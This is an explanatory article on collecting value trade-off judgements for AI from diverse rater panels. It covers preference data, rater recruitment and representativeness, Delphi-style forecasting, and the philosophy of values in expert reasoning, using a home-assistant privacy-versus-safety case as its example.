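# Eliciting value trade-offs for AI from panels of diverse raters

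## What the panels are asked, and why

Eliciting value trade-offs from panels is a way of collecting human judgements about how an AI system should act when two things people care about, such as privacy and safety, conflict. A developer, or a researcher working with one, brings together a varied group of people and gives them a case. The group works out what each available action would probably lead to. Each member then marks the point at which their approval of the action would turn to disapproval. This method is more a proposal than an established practice. Researchers have tried its parts separately, and most published work on aligning AI with human values collects data in a much simpler way.

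A rater is a person whose judgements a developer collects as data for training or testing an AI system. Raters usually work alone, but they become a panel when they consider the same cases and exchange information or reasons. Deliberation is the structured form of that exchange, and it takes place before they judge. A value trade-off is how much of one valued thing a person would give up for a given amount of another. Aggregation is combining many people's judgements into one answer or score by any rule, such as taking a majority vote, averaging, or training a model on everybody's answers at once.

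Suppose an elderly woman lives alone with a home assistant, a speaker with a few sensors, and has told it to keep her affairs private. For two days she has slept most of the time, skipped meals and answered slowly, and the assistant's software now assigns some probability to her being ill. Should the assistant message a relative?

Surveys cover similar cases, but not the specific decision in this one. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) lists many AI uses, including relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent. Each rating applies to the use as a whole, so a developer can learn from the ratings how people feel about robot carers in general, but not whether this robot should contact the relative tonight.

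### How developers usually collect preferences

Researchers usually ask raters to choose between texts. A language model generates two (sometimes more) responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one by a criterion the researchers set, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Increasingly, another language model picks instead of a person. The recorded choices are called preference data.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found this design typical of the 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 that they read. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The team drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, so the sample leans towards preference methods. The team's readers also agreed with each other only about 75% of the time on whether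 a paper defines value, which is weak after allowing for chance agreement. Still, only a very large error in the figures would change the broad picture.

In outline, training starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden quality score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more often raters choose the higher-scoring response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when this assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the data. The training software then uses a large number of choices to estimate a reward model, a function that scores any response, including those no rater saw. A further round of training adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of comparisons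 to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that predictions about which response wins depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change them. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and there is no score at which approval begins. This matters for trade-offs because a rater who thinks both of the assistant's options are bad still has to pick one, and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers that she would have refused both.

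Pooling similarly loses information about disagreement. If 60 of 100 raters choose the alert, the fitted gap is the same whether 60 firmly hold one view and 40 the other, or all 100 are nearly indifferent.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose three raters see two replies, one in which the assistant alerts the relative and one in which it keeps quiet and checks again in the evening. All three pick the alert, so the dataset holds three identical labels, but their reasons differ. The first rater thinks that even a small chance of serious illness justifies overriding the user's request. The second cares a great deal about privacy but took the symptoms for a stroke, and would have chosen silence if she had thought a cold more likely. The third found the wording of the quiet reply rude. If the case instead gave a one-in-twenty chance of serious illness, the first rater would still choose the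 alert and the second would switch to silence. We couldn't predict the third rater's choice from an objection to the wording.

Amanda Askell gave a more everyday example in a 2018 talk on having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. A buyer is choosing between a road bike and a fixed-gear bike that costs $100 less. The road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and she would happily pay the extra $100 for that. If she gives this reason instead of only answering "the road bike", the shop can predict other choices of hers too, which was Askell's argument for looking for the reasons behind answers. But the shop still knows only that the easier ride is worth at least $100 to her, and would have to ask whether she would pay $300.

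In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models infer a user's values or stylistic preferences from choices that could reflect either. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user who always preferred, for example, an option that combined avoiding harm with formal language to one that combined justice with informal language. Then they swapped the pairing, so that avoiding harm came with informal language, and asked the model what the user would choose. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the style otherwise; guessing would have followed the value 50% of the time. Going from 5 examples to 40 made no difference, which is unsurprising because the added examples paired values and styles in the same way.

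This was a worst case by design. In real data a value and a style rarely coincide perfectly, and the researchers only gave the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, examples in a prompt rather than training them on the examples. The 30% is therefore a poor guide to what a current system would learn from a large preference dataset. A side test is more useful here. When the researchers told the models which values were at stake, the models predicted the user's choices well, so much of the difficulty lay in inferring the value from the choices.

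People who build test cases run into the same problem. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduces a set of dilemmas for AI systems, each with two possible actions. The values behind each action had to be added in a separate step, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed them. Human annotators checked 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas and rated how strongly the value supported the action, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. These ratings make the labels plausible, but they do not establish that a person who chose the action had that value in mind. Asking a different kind of question does not automatically fix this. OpenAI remarked in 2025 that participants in its own exercise had judged behaviours without weighing trade-offs.

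### Preference, value and forecast

The rater who took the symptoms for a stroke combined a preference, her values and a forecast in one click. Her preference was for one reply over the other in that situation. Her values are what she cares about and would stand by on reflection, here privacy and the user's health. Her forecast was her belief about what was wrong with the user and what would happen next. To distinguish preferences from values, Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated what people want from what they want to want.

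A wrong forecast can distort a person's preferences without changing the values behind them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking has negligible effects on his health. An AI system that learned from his choices would help him smoke. The paper leaves open whether it should do that or act on what he would want if he knew the facts. A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving raters the relevant facts before asking for their judgements, provided that those facts are accurate.

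### The four steps

Panel members answer questions about forecasts and values at different times, so that a difference in one is not mistaken for a difference in the other. For the home assistant, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Describe the case. Every member reads the same account of what the assistant has observed, what the user asked for and what the assistant is able to do.
2. Agree on likely outcomes. The panel produces an agreed forecast, meaning a shared account of an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. If the assistant sends the alert and the user is ill, she probably gets treatment sooner. If she is well, she may be angry and stop trusting the device. The panel does the same for staying silent.
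3. Mark individual switching points. A switching point is the level of a varied quantity at which a rater moves between approval and disapproval. Here the quantity is the probability that the user is ill, and each member gives a figure alone.
4. Record the spread and the reasons. The record keeps every member's switching point, with the reason for it, alongside any average.

The panel agrees on a probability of illness, then varies it to find each member's switching point. Comparing that point with the agreed figure shows what it implies for tonight. While the probability varies, everything else in the forecast has to stay fixed, including how soon the relative could come, how much an early visit would help, and how the user would react. If one member silently assumes that the relative lives next door and another that he lives abroad, their switching points will differ for reasons unrelated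 to privacy.

In an invented example, five members would approve of an alert once the probability of illness reaches 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. If the agreed forecast is 40%, three approve and two disapprove. At 20%, two approve and three disapprove. A developer who had asked for a simple choice at a single probability would have seen only one of those majorities. With the switching points, the developer could set the threshold at the middle value, 30%. The member at 90% would then see the assistant override the user's request in many cases where he thinks it should have kept quiet.

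The procedure does not settle whether 30% is the right number to use. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They want AI to follow "the will of humanity", which they define as all people's considered judgements across possible futures. They accept that reaching a single decision from these judgements requires an aggregation rule, but they do not endorse one. Another question is whether a value deserves weight merely because somebody on the panel holds it. SCAI's *Question 6*, from the 2023 Singapore Conference on AI, asks how to elicit the values and norms for AI systems, and warns that people can have abhorrent ones.

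### Whether anyone has joined the steps

The idea of separating beliefs from values predates its use for AI. In futarchy, a system of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, citizens vote on goals, and betting markets are used to predict which policies would achieve them. The published work most similar to the four steps is *fair collective efficient altruism*, a post on the forum LessWrong about decisions with vast effects on the future, such as whether to colonise space.

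In the post's first stage, a group jointly lists the futures that each option might produce and estimates their probabilities. In the second stage, each member separately estimates which option each being that the decision might affect would want the group to choose. The group averages these estimates, giving more weight to members whose estimates are more precise and more independent of the others', and uses the averages as the odds of an imaginary lottery among the options. A being counts as approving of an option if it would prefer that option to the lottery. Each member estimates the share of affected beings that would approve of each option, and the option with the highest estimated share wins. One variant uses a gamble that gives a being its favourite option with some probability and otherwise falls back on the lottery. Members estimate the probability at which the being would be indifferent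 between this gamble and the option under discussion.

The post has both halves, a shared forecast followed by individual judgements against a cut-off, but it differs from the panel procedure in important ways. The indifference probability measures how much a being likes an option compared with a gamble over the other options, whereas the home assistant needs the probability of illness at which a person would want the call made. The members judge on behalf of others, including other species, and the averaging hides differences between members that a developer would want to see. The author calls the proposal "highly speculative" and reports no trial.

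Other work covers only parts of this process. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), researchers showed people scenarios of harm from AI and asked them to rate possible countermeasures one by one. Each countermeasure got at least five ratings per scenario, and the researchers used the standard deviation of agreement to identify controversial ones. Participants therefore worked from a common description, and the study recorded the spread of their ratings. But the researchers supplied the scenarios, participants had no forecast to negotiate, and they rated how much they agreed instead of saying at what point they would stop approving.

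The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) approaches the subject through rater error. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists as an open question whether alignment improves when people discuss their preferences before rating. The agenda assumes that an output has a quality that someone could know in principle, so raters can be wrong about it. That assumption fits the question of whether the user is ill much better than the question of how much her privacy is worth. AISI's 2026 grant announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes three projects, all on other problems. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* logs every argument and vote by an ethics panel on a hard policy choice. The panel consists of language models playing personas, so the project collects no human judgements, though it may help a committee rehearse its arguments.

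Searches of forum posts, AISI's publications and research preprints found no trial in which human raters first agreed on a forecast and then gave individual switching points for an AI system's behaviour. The evidence comes from studies of the procedure's separate parts, most of them run for other purposes. A developer who wants to use the whole procedure has to ask whether the judgements are stable, meaning that the same people would choose about the same switching points next month, and a second panel of similar people would too. The developer also has to ask whether a panel's single answer hides disagreement among its members.

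## Choosing who sits on the panel

A developer has to decide whose switching points to collect for the home assistant. Old people who live alone are obvious candidates, and so are their relatives, but a regulator might prefer a cross-section of the whole country. After choosing a population, the developer usually takes volunteers from an online pool and applies quotas, draws people at random, or recruits from particular communities.

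### Online pools, random draws and particular communities

Companies such as Prolific keep large pools of people who have signed up for paid online tasks. Researchers can set quotas, for instance that half the participants are women and a fifth are over 65. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited this way for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They matched their British and American samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the finished samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures. On characteristics without a quota, such a sample resembles the people who sign up for paid tasks. An 80-year-old with a Prolific account, for example, is probably more at ease with technology than most 80-year-olds, and so may be a poor guide to what a device should do for them.

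Working conditions may also affect raters' answers. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite studies in which raters under heavy workloads and strict quality checks tended to put what they thought the client expected ahead of their own views. A developer can therefore hire a varied group and still get fairly uniform answers.

For a random draw, organisers invite people by lot from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as a register of addresses. Most people usually decline. Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore often draw a second time among those who accept, dividing them into strata by age, sex, education or region and giving each stratum its share of the seats. This stratified draw reaches people who would never join an online pool, but it still misses everyone who declines, and the strata correct only for characteristics that the organisers measured.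 Self-selection is probably a milder problem than in an online pool, but a random draw costs much more.

Targeted recruitment makes sense when a decision mainly affects a small group, and researchers used it for STELA, a project with 44 participants. For the home assistant, a developer could recruit a dozen frail people who live alone at day centres. This would give some idea of how much people in that situation disagree, which a national sample of the same size could not, but it would not show how common their views are in the country. Day-centre recruits would also differ from frail people who never leave the house.

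### The arithmetic of small panels

Suppose a group makes up 8% of the population and a developer fills every seat with an independent random draw. Each seat has a 0.92 probability of going to someone outside the group, so a panel of 12 has no member from the group with probability 0.92^12, or about 37%. It has exactly one about 38% of the time, and two or more about 25% of the time. A panel of 100 has no member from the group with probability 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. A 95% chance of at least one member requires a panel of 36, and a 95% chance of at least two requires a panel of 58.

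A random panel is much more likely to miss narrower groups. If a group is 8% of the population and half its members are over 60, those older members are 4% of the population, and a random panel of 12 includes none of them 61% of the time.

Quotas fix the number of seats a group gets instead of leaving it to chance. A proportional quota would give a group with 8% of the population 0.96 of 12 seats, so one seat in practice. The developer could reserve three seats instead, so that members of the group can disagree with each other, but the group would then hold 25% of the panel. To estimate the average view of the whole population, the developer would count each of those three members as 0.08/0.25 = 0.32 of a person and each of the other nine as 0.92/0.75, or about 1.23. These weights correct the group's share of the average, but the estimate of the group's own views still comes from only three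 people.

Running several panels also makes it less likely that the group is left out entirely. With eight random panels of 12, or 96 people in total, the chance that no panel includes a member of the group is about 0.03%. On average, though, three of the eight panels would have no member of the group, and another three would have only one. If members of the group know something about how their own families would react to an alert from the assistant, those panels may agree on a worse forecast. A developer with several panels therefore still has a reason to use quotas in each, or to convene one panel made up only of group members.

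### PRISM

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Outside Britain and the United States, they ran 33 separate country studies so that a few countries with many active workers would not crowd out the rest. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. In total, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

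Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two groups' ratings may come from what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for nearly identical prompts from different people. In one cluster of these prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People in clusters like this one still preferred different answers. The overall ranking of the models also varied by region. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among those in Asia. But random sets of 100 participants also ranked the top ten models quite differently, so some of the regional variation could be chance.

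The team also ran a simulation similar to choosing a panel. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the British and American samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would suit everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American data, groups of 100 men also chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size.

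Groups of 100 White Americans appeared to pick models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative groups of 100, but that left non-White participants worse off. A developer who judged panels by average satisfaction alone would therefore have preferred an all-White panel. No panel could have picked a model that pleased everybody, since people in the American sample rated even the most popular model above the other answers on their screen only 45% of the time.

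### DICES

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer raters than PRISM but had many of them judge each conversation. Rating projects typically get three to five people to do so. One part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, each judged by the same 123 American raters. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For each of the 350, raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe".

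For the 350 conversations, the team aimed for ten raters in each of 12 cells, crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, mostly signs of rushing or of giving the same label throughout. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age group and 27 in the oldest, so the panel was uneven by age despite the balanced design. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) adds that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the warning signs. That check catches careless raters, but on a panel meant to record minority views, it could also remove people who hold those views.

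One conversation shows how much the mix of raters can matter. A person proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. An all-White panel would probably have passed it. But seven of the 23 Black raters did not call it unsafe, so a developer who chose just one of the 23 at random would have had a 30% chance of choosing someone who did not object.

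Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, so the gap is not typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, combinations of race and gender made a clear difference, but neither did alone. They estimated from their model that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, although that estimate is based on at most two dozen women.

The choice between lay raters and specialists also mattered. Aroyo and colleagues compared the raters' majority verdict on each of the 350 conversations with that of an in-house safety expert. The two differed on 34%, and in nearly all of these cases the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Replacing the experts with a diverse panel would therefore have made the labels more lenient overall, but the data don't show who was right.

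### How much a rater's background explains

Group differences like these can be real and still be little help in predicting a particular person's ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analyzed ten sets of subjective ratings, mostly of social media posts. They estimated that facts about the rater could predict between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance (a standard measure of how much the ratings differ), depending on the dataset. Differences between the texts usually explained much more, and neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%.

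For comparison, the same kind of analysis was run on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and facts about the voter explained 72% of the variation. Those facts included political attitudes as well as demographics such as age and gender. The share explained is therefore not always low, and a panel asked about a politically charged trade-off might divide along more predictable lines. The analysis of the ratings also left out combinations of characteristics, which had clear effects in the DICES data.

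Other estimates vary a good deal. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined judgments of whether tweets are sexist and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and random error together. In *iNews* (2025), which measured how stirred up people feel when they read the news, the news items alone explained 13.1% of the variance, and adding a detailed description of each reader raised this to 28.6%. Homan and colleagues report a similar 28% to 30% for DICES, but their figure also includes the effect of the phase in which the team collected the ratings, which made the largest difference.

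Three teams have analysed the same set of offensiveness ratings, in which 262 Americans scored Reddit comments on a five-point scale. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reported significant differences by race and age. Hispanic or Latino raters, for example, scored comments about 0.4 points lower than the reference group. Hu and Collier found that facts about the rater explained 2.9% of the variance in these ratings. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found no rater characteristic with a clear effect of its own, although older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words.

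The disagreement probably comes down to how the teams treated repeated ratings. Each participant scored about 50 comments. If one Hispanic participant happens to be lenient, an analysis that ignores who gave which score counts her 50 lenient scores as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Hispanic raters. Maurer and colleagues gave every rater a personal baseline, and they suggest this may be why the group differences disappeared. Their method also deliberately pushes small effects towards zero, so it could have missed some.

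Another of their tests bears on whether one panel member can represent a group. They took 4,309 people from several countries who had rated the toxicity of online comments, split them at random into halves with similar demographics, and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects that stood out did so in both halves. Some of that mismatch arises because an effect just above the cut-off in one half can fall just below it in the other. Still, a difference in how Egyptian raters responded to abusive words appeared in only one half. If a sample of roughly 2,000 people is too small to establish that difference reliably, one Egyptian on a panel of 12 can't establish it either.

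Inferring a person's view from her group's average is an example of the ecological fallacy, a term that *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies to rating data. It is also easy to make the reverse mistake of treating a panel's only member from a group as speaking for the whole group.

None of this work asked anyone for a switching point, and most of it concerned offensive language or chatbot safety, so the percentages may not carry over to value trade-offs. Quotas are still worth having because they ensure that no group they cover is missing from the panel. But a developer should also ask members about experience relevant to the case. For the home assistant, having nursed a parent or been ill while living alone could easily matter more than ethnicity. Some researchers go further and describe each rater with a value profile, a short text on what the person cares about.

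### Other languages and missing numbers

Like many panels, PRISM included only English speakers, and OpenAI's 2025 exercise also required participants to read English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which 66% of the comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Ten raters per prompt is a lot by the usual standards, but ten chosen at random would include nobody from a group that makes up 8% of the population on 43% of prompts.

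Community Alignment also found that a language model's default answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Diverse raters then have little to disagree about, so the study deliberately generated answers that differed.

Peter and Devlin describe an even larger project, under way in 2025, that was gathering views on ten uses of AI from around 15,000 people in five countries. Raters who work alone can each use their own language, but panel members have to talk to each other, so recruiting across languages means paying for interpreters or running separate panels. Meta drew separate samples in several countries for its community forum on AI.

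For most published alignment work, readers cannot check any of this. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 papers they reviewed gave the number of raters. Most of those pools had fewer than 100 people, though one had 13,000. They also report that 77% of papers used human raters but left out the number. The two figures are inconsistent, because 29 papers would be the remaining 23% only if there were about 126 papers in total. Neither figure is precise, since the reviewers agreed with each other on this item only 64% of the time, but both indicate that most papers left the number out. Without it, readers cannot calculate how likely it is that an 8% group had no rater.

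## Agreeing on likely outcomes before judging them

Members of a panel can reach the same verdict from different forecasts and different values. Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that the user is ill, and she would approve of an alert at anything above 50%. Ben thinks the chance is only 10%, but he dreads the thought of her lying ill and alone, so he would approve at anything above 5%. If a doctor persuaded both of them that the chance is 30%, only Ben would still want the alert.

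Raters with the same values can also reach opposite verdicts. Carla and David would both approve if the chance of illness were at least 30%, but Carla thinks it is 40% and David thinks it is 20%, so only Carla approves. They already agree about privacy, so discussing it wouldn't settle their dispute, but a better reading of the symptoms would.

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond spent his career studying such cases. He held that people dispute what the facts are, what will happen, what ought to happen and what to do, and that much conflict has little to do with who gains and who loses. A verdict answers only the question of what to do. *In Search of Common Ground*, a summary of research on American gun-policy experts, gives a practical reason for finding out which dispute people are having. If the experts mainly disagree about which policies would achieve their objectives, better research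 could help, but it would do much less for a dispute about the objectives themselves.

So the panel agrees on its forecast before anyone gives a switching point. This order probably matters too, because a member who has already argued for the alert in front of the others has a motive to judge illness likely.

### How a panel reaches a forecast

The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Panel members answer a question privately, an organiser sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the members answer again. Delphi is a form of structured expert elicitation, in which the organisers fix in advance the questions, the order of events and the rule for combining answers. Another form, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate),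 adds a discussion between the two private rounds.

For the home assistant, the step could go like this.

1. List the outcomes. Members write down privately what might follow from an alert and from silence, and the organiser merges the lists. Each outcome should be something that an observer could check, such as "she unplugs the device within a month" instead of "she feels betrayed".
2. Take private estimates. Each member gives a probability of illness, then the probability of each outcome if she is ill and if she is well. It helps to ask for a lowest and highest plausible figure as well as a best guess.
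3. Share the estimates and the reasons, without names.
4. Estimate again, still privately.
5. Record the agreed forecast, usually the median or the average, with the range that remains and the reasons of anyone far from the middle.

Asking for separate estimates in the second step lets the organiser vary the probability of illness later, when looking for members' switching points, without asking for new treatment estimates. Suppose the panel estimates a 40% chance that the user is ill, and thinks that an ill user would get timely treatment half the time after an alert and a fifth of the time without one. The alert then raises the chance that she is ill and gets timely treatment from 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If members had estimated the 8% and the 20% directly, both figures would be out of date as soon as the organiser changed the probability of illness.

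Members' reasons matter even when their estimates match. One member may rely on the skipped meals and another on the slow answers, and they reach the same figure because this user shows both signs. Their estimates would differ for a user who answers slowly but eats well. Hammond and his colleague Jeryl Mumpower described this pattern in 1974 and called it false agreement. An organiser who collects reasons can spot it and add a case in which only one of the signs is present.

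### Whether a second round improves accuracy

Estimates nearly always move closer together in the second round, but that alone doesn't make the panel's average more accurate. Suppose five members first put the chance of illness at 10%, 25%, 40%, 50% and 75%, then revise their estimates to 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% after seeing each other's figures. The range shrinks from 65 points to 20, but the average stays at 40%. If medical records showed that 25% of users with these symptoms turn out to be ill, the panel's average would be 15 points too high in both rounds.

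This happens because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. In the example, the members' average squared error falls from 715 to 275 and the variance falls from 490 to 50, which leaves 225, or 15 squared, in both rounds. The typical member's estimate has improved, but the panel's average is no more accurate than before. For the average to improve, the members who were furthest off have to move more than those who were nearly right.

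Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of independent estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. A developer would have roughly that plain average after the first round, so this is decent evidence for holding a second. However, they found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and many of the experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from judging whether a stranger is ill. Members may also change their estimates simply because they are in the minority.

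Hammond and the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied such exchanges using pairs of people who weighed the same evidence differently. Each person made a private judgement and told the other. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer both could accept, then privately reconsidered, and the experimenters showed them the correct answer. Over many trials the partners came to weigh the evidence in similar ways, but they still disagreed because each applied the new approach less consistently than the old one. Brehmer reported in 1976 that this inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than any difference in how the partners weighed the evidence.

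A gap that remains after the second round may therefore be partly noise. The organiser can check by giving each member several similar cases, including a disguised repeat. If David says 20% for one version and 35% for the other, his own inconsistency could explain much of his 20-point gap with Carla. Feedback can also help. Hammond and Brehmer built a program that let people see how they were weighing the evidence, compare it with someone else's approach and change it. This kind of feedback reduced conflict faster.

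### The Denver police ammunition dispute

The clearest case of a public body separating forecasts from values comes from a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In 1974 the city's police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it thought too weak to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he claimed would flatten on impact and so stop people more effectively, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. The city held hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it.

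When Hammond and Leonard Adelman stepped in, the two sides were arguing about particular bullets, so every speaker was making claims about both ballistics and policing. Council members were judging ballistics and ballistics experts were making policy, though neither group was qualified to do so. Hammond and Adelman, who published the study in 1976, first asked the policymakers what they cared about in a bullet, and arrived at stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on those three dimensions, without recommending any. Officials and citizens judged how much each dimension should count, and the final calculation gave equal weight to the experts' ratings on all three.

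The calculation identified a bullet that the experts had rated as more effective at stopping people than the department's standard one and less likely to cause injury or endanger bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

This result is impressive, but it was easier to reach than it looks, because a bullet that beats the old one on all three dimensions is better under any set of positive weights. Nobody had to give up safety for bystanders to get more stopping power, and the weights mattered only for choosing among the other candidates. Much of the apparent conflict of values came from assuming that stopping power and injury had to rise together, and the experts' ratings showed that they did not. The home assistant may have no option that is better on every dimension, since messaging the relative discloses something about the user however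 tactfully the assistant words it.

Weighting the outcomes equally was a value judgement too, though an easy one to miss. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated across the bullets, so giving each a third of the weight came close to counting one quality twice. A panel could make the same mistake by listing "the user is angry", "the user feels watched" and "the user distrusts the device" as separate outcomes.

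Measurement can replace some expert judgement. In 1973 the Law Enforcement Standards Laboratory, a federal body, commissioned army scientists to study what police bullets do to the people they hit. The laboratory's report, *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, describes a model of how bullets incapacitate people and uses it to compare factory-loaded cartridges. The council could not have learned from such a test how much extra injury to a suspect was acceptable.

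In Denver, experts estimated the outcomes and other people supplied the weights, whereas the panel's members do both. A developer could move closer to the Denver arrangement by having geriatric nurses estimate the probability of illness, though the rest of the panel probably knows as much as the nurses about how an independent old woman would react to being reported to her nephew.

### Values in the forecast itself

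The Denver method assumes that experts can describe effects without their own values influencing the description. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk.

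Heather Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, extends the argument to people who advise the public. She argues that because others rely on what experts tell them, experts have a responsibility to consider the consequences of error when they make empirical claims. A nurse on the panel has to decide whether "answers slowly" amounts to confusion, and if she decides it does, her estimate of illness goes up. She might reasonably lean that way in a doubtful case, since a missed stroke is worse than an unnecessary visit, but then her forecast already includes part of her value judgement.

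In his classic 1956 reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses; they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The panel follows this advice when it records "40%" instead of "ill". *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg 2024) likewise proposes a return to decision theory, which keeps the probabilities of outcomes separate from how good or bad those outcomes are until someone has to choose. But Rudner had already objected that someone who reports 40% has accepted the claim that the probability is 40%. The nurse also had to classify the slow answers before she could give a number.

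Philosophers have mostly sided with Rudner and Douglas. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among those who work on the question that value-free science is untenable, and finds that recent defences of it generally fail. Stamenkovic, in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, partly disagrees. He wants to minimise the influence of values when scientists accept or reject claims, though he does not claim to eliminate it. One argument he wants to revive is that scientists should respect the autonomy of the people who use their results.

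That argument matters a good deal on a panel. Suppose the nurse thinks that illness is 30% likely but reports 50% to be safe, then sets a low switching point for the same reason. Her fear of a missed stroke then counts twice in her own verdict. It also affects the other panelists' verdicts without their knowledge, because they rely on her forecast. Douglas's view doesn't justify inflating the forecast. *Values in Science* discusses the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values, and on the usual reading, values may affect how much evidence a person demands but may never replace evidence.

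The nurse would do better to record that she is unsure how to classify the slow answers. She can report 30% if they are signs of ordinary tiredness and 50% if they are signs of confusion, so the panel can see how much her estimate depends on the classification.

The procedure may also not need to separate facts from values perfectly. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981), Allan Mazur considered a "science court", where scientists would rule on the factual side of disputes about technology. He recognized that a claim such as "drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful" is intrinsically hard to disprove, so a judge has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. He still thought the court could work without fully separating facts from values, provided that it removed blatant value statements. A panel can do the same by striking "abandons her" and "spies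 on her" from its list of outcomes.

### Values and beliefs about risk

Inductive risk arises even for careful people who know what they are doing. More awkwardly, values may also shape what people believe the facts are, without their noticing. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to settle disputed facts in ways that support the groups they identify with.

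In one experiment, Kahan's team showed 1,350 Americans a video from a US Supreme Court case about whether a driver fleeing the police had put the public in deadly danger. The footage was filmed from inside the pursuing police cars, and the Court had posted it on its website and invited people to make up their own minds. A majority of the sample agreed with the Court on the main issues, but opinion divided sharply along cultural and ideological lines. This happened even though everyone had watched the same film, which is about as close as a panel could get to having identical information.

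Kahan and Donald Braman argued in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) that people filter evidence through their values, so spreading sound information, however widely, will not end disagreement. If they are right, sharing reasons and estimating again would not bring a panel to agreement, at least on a subject such as gun control.

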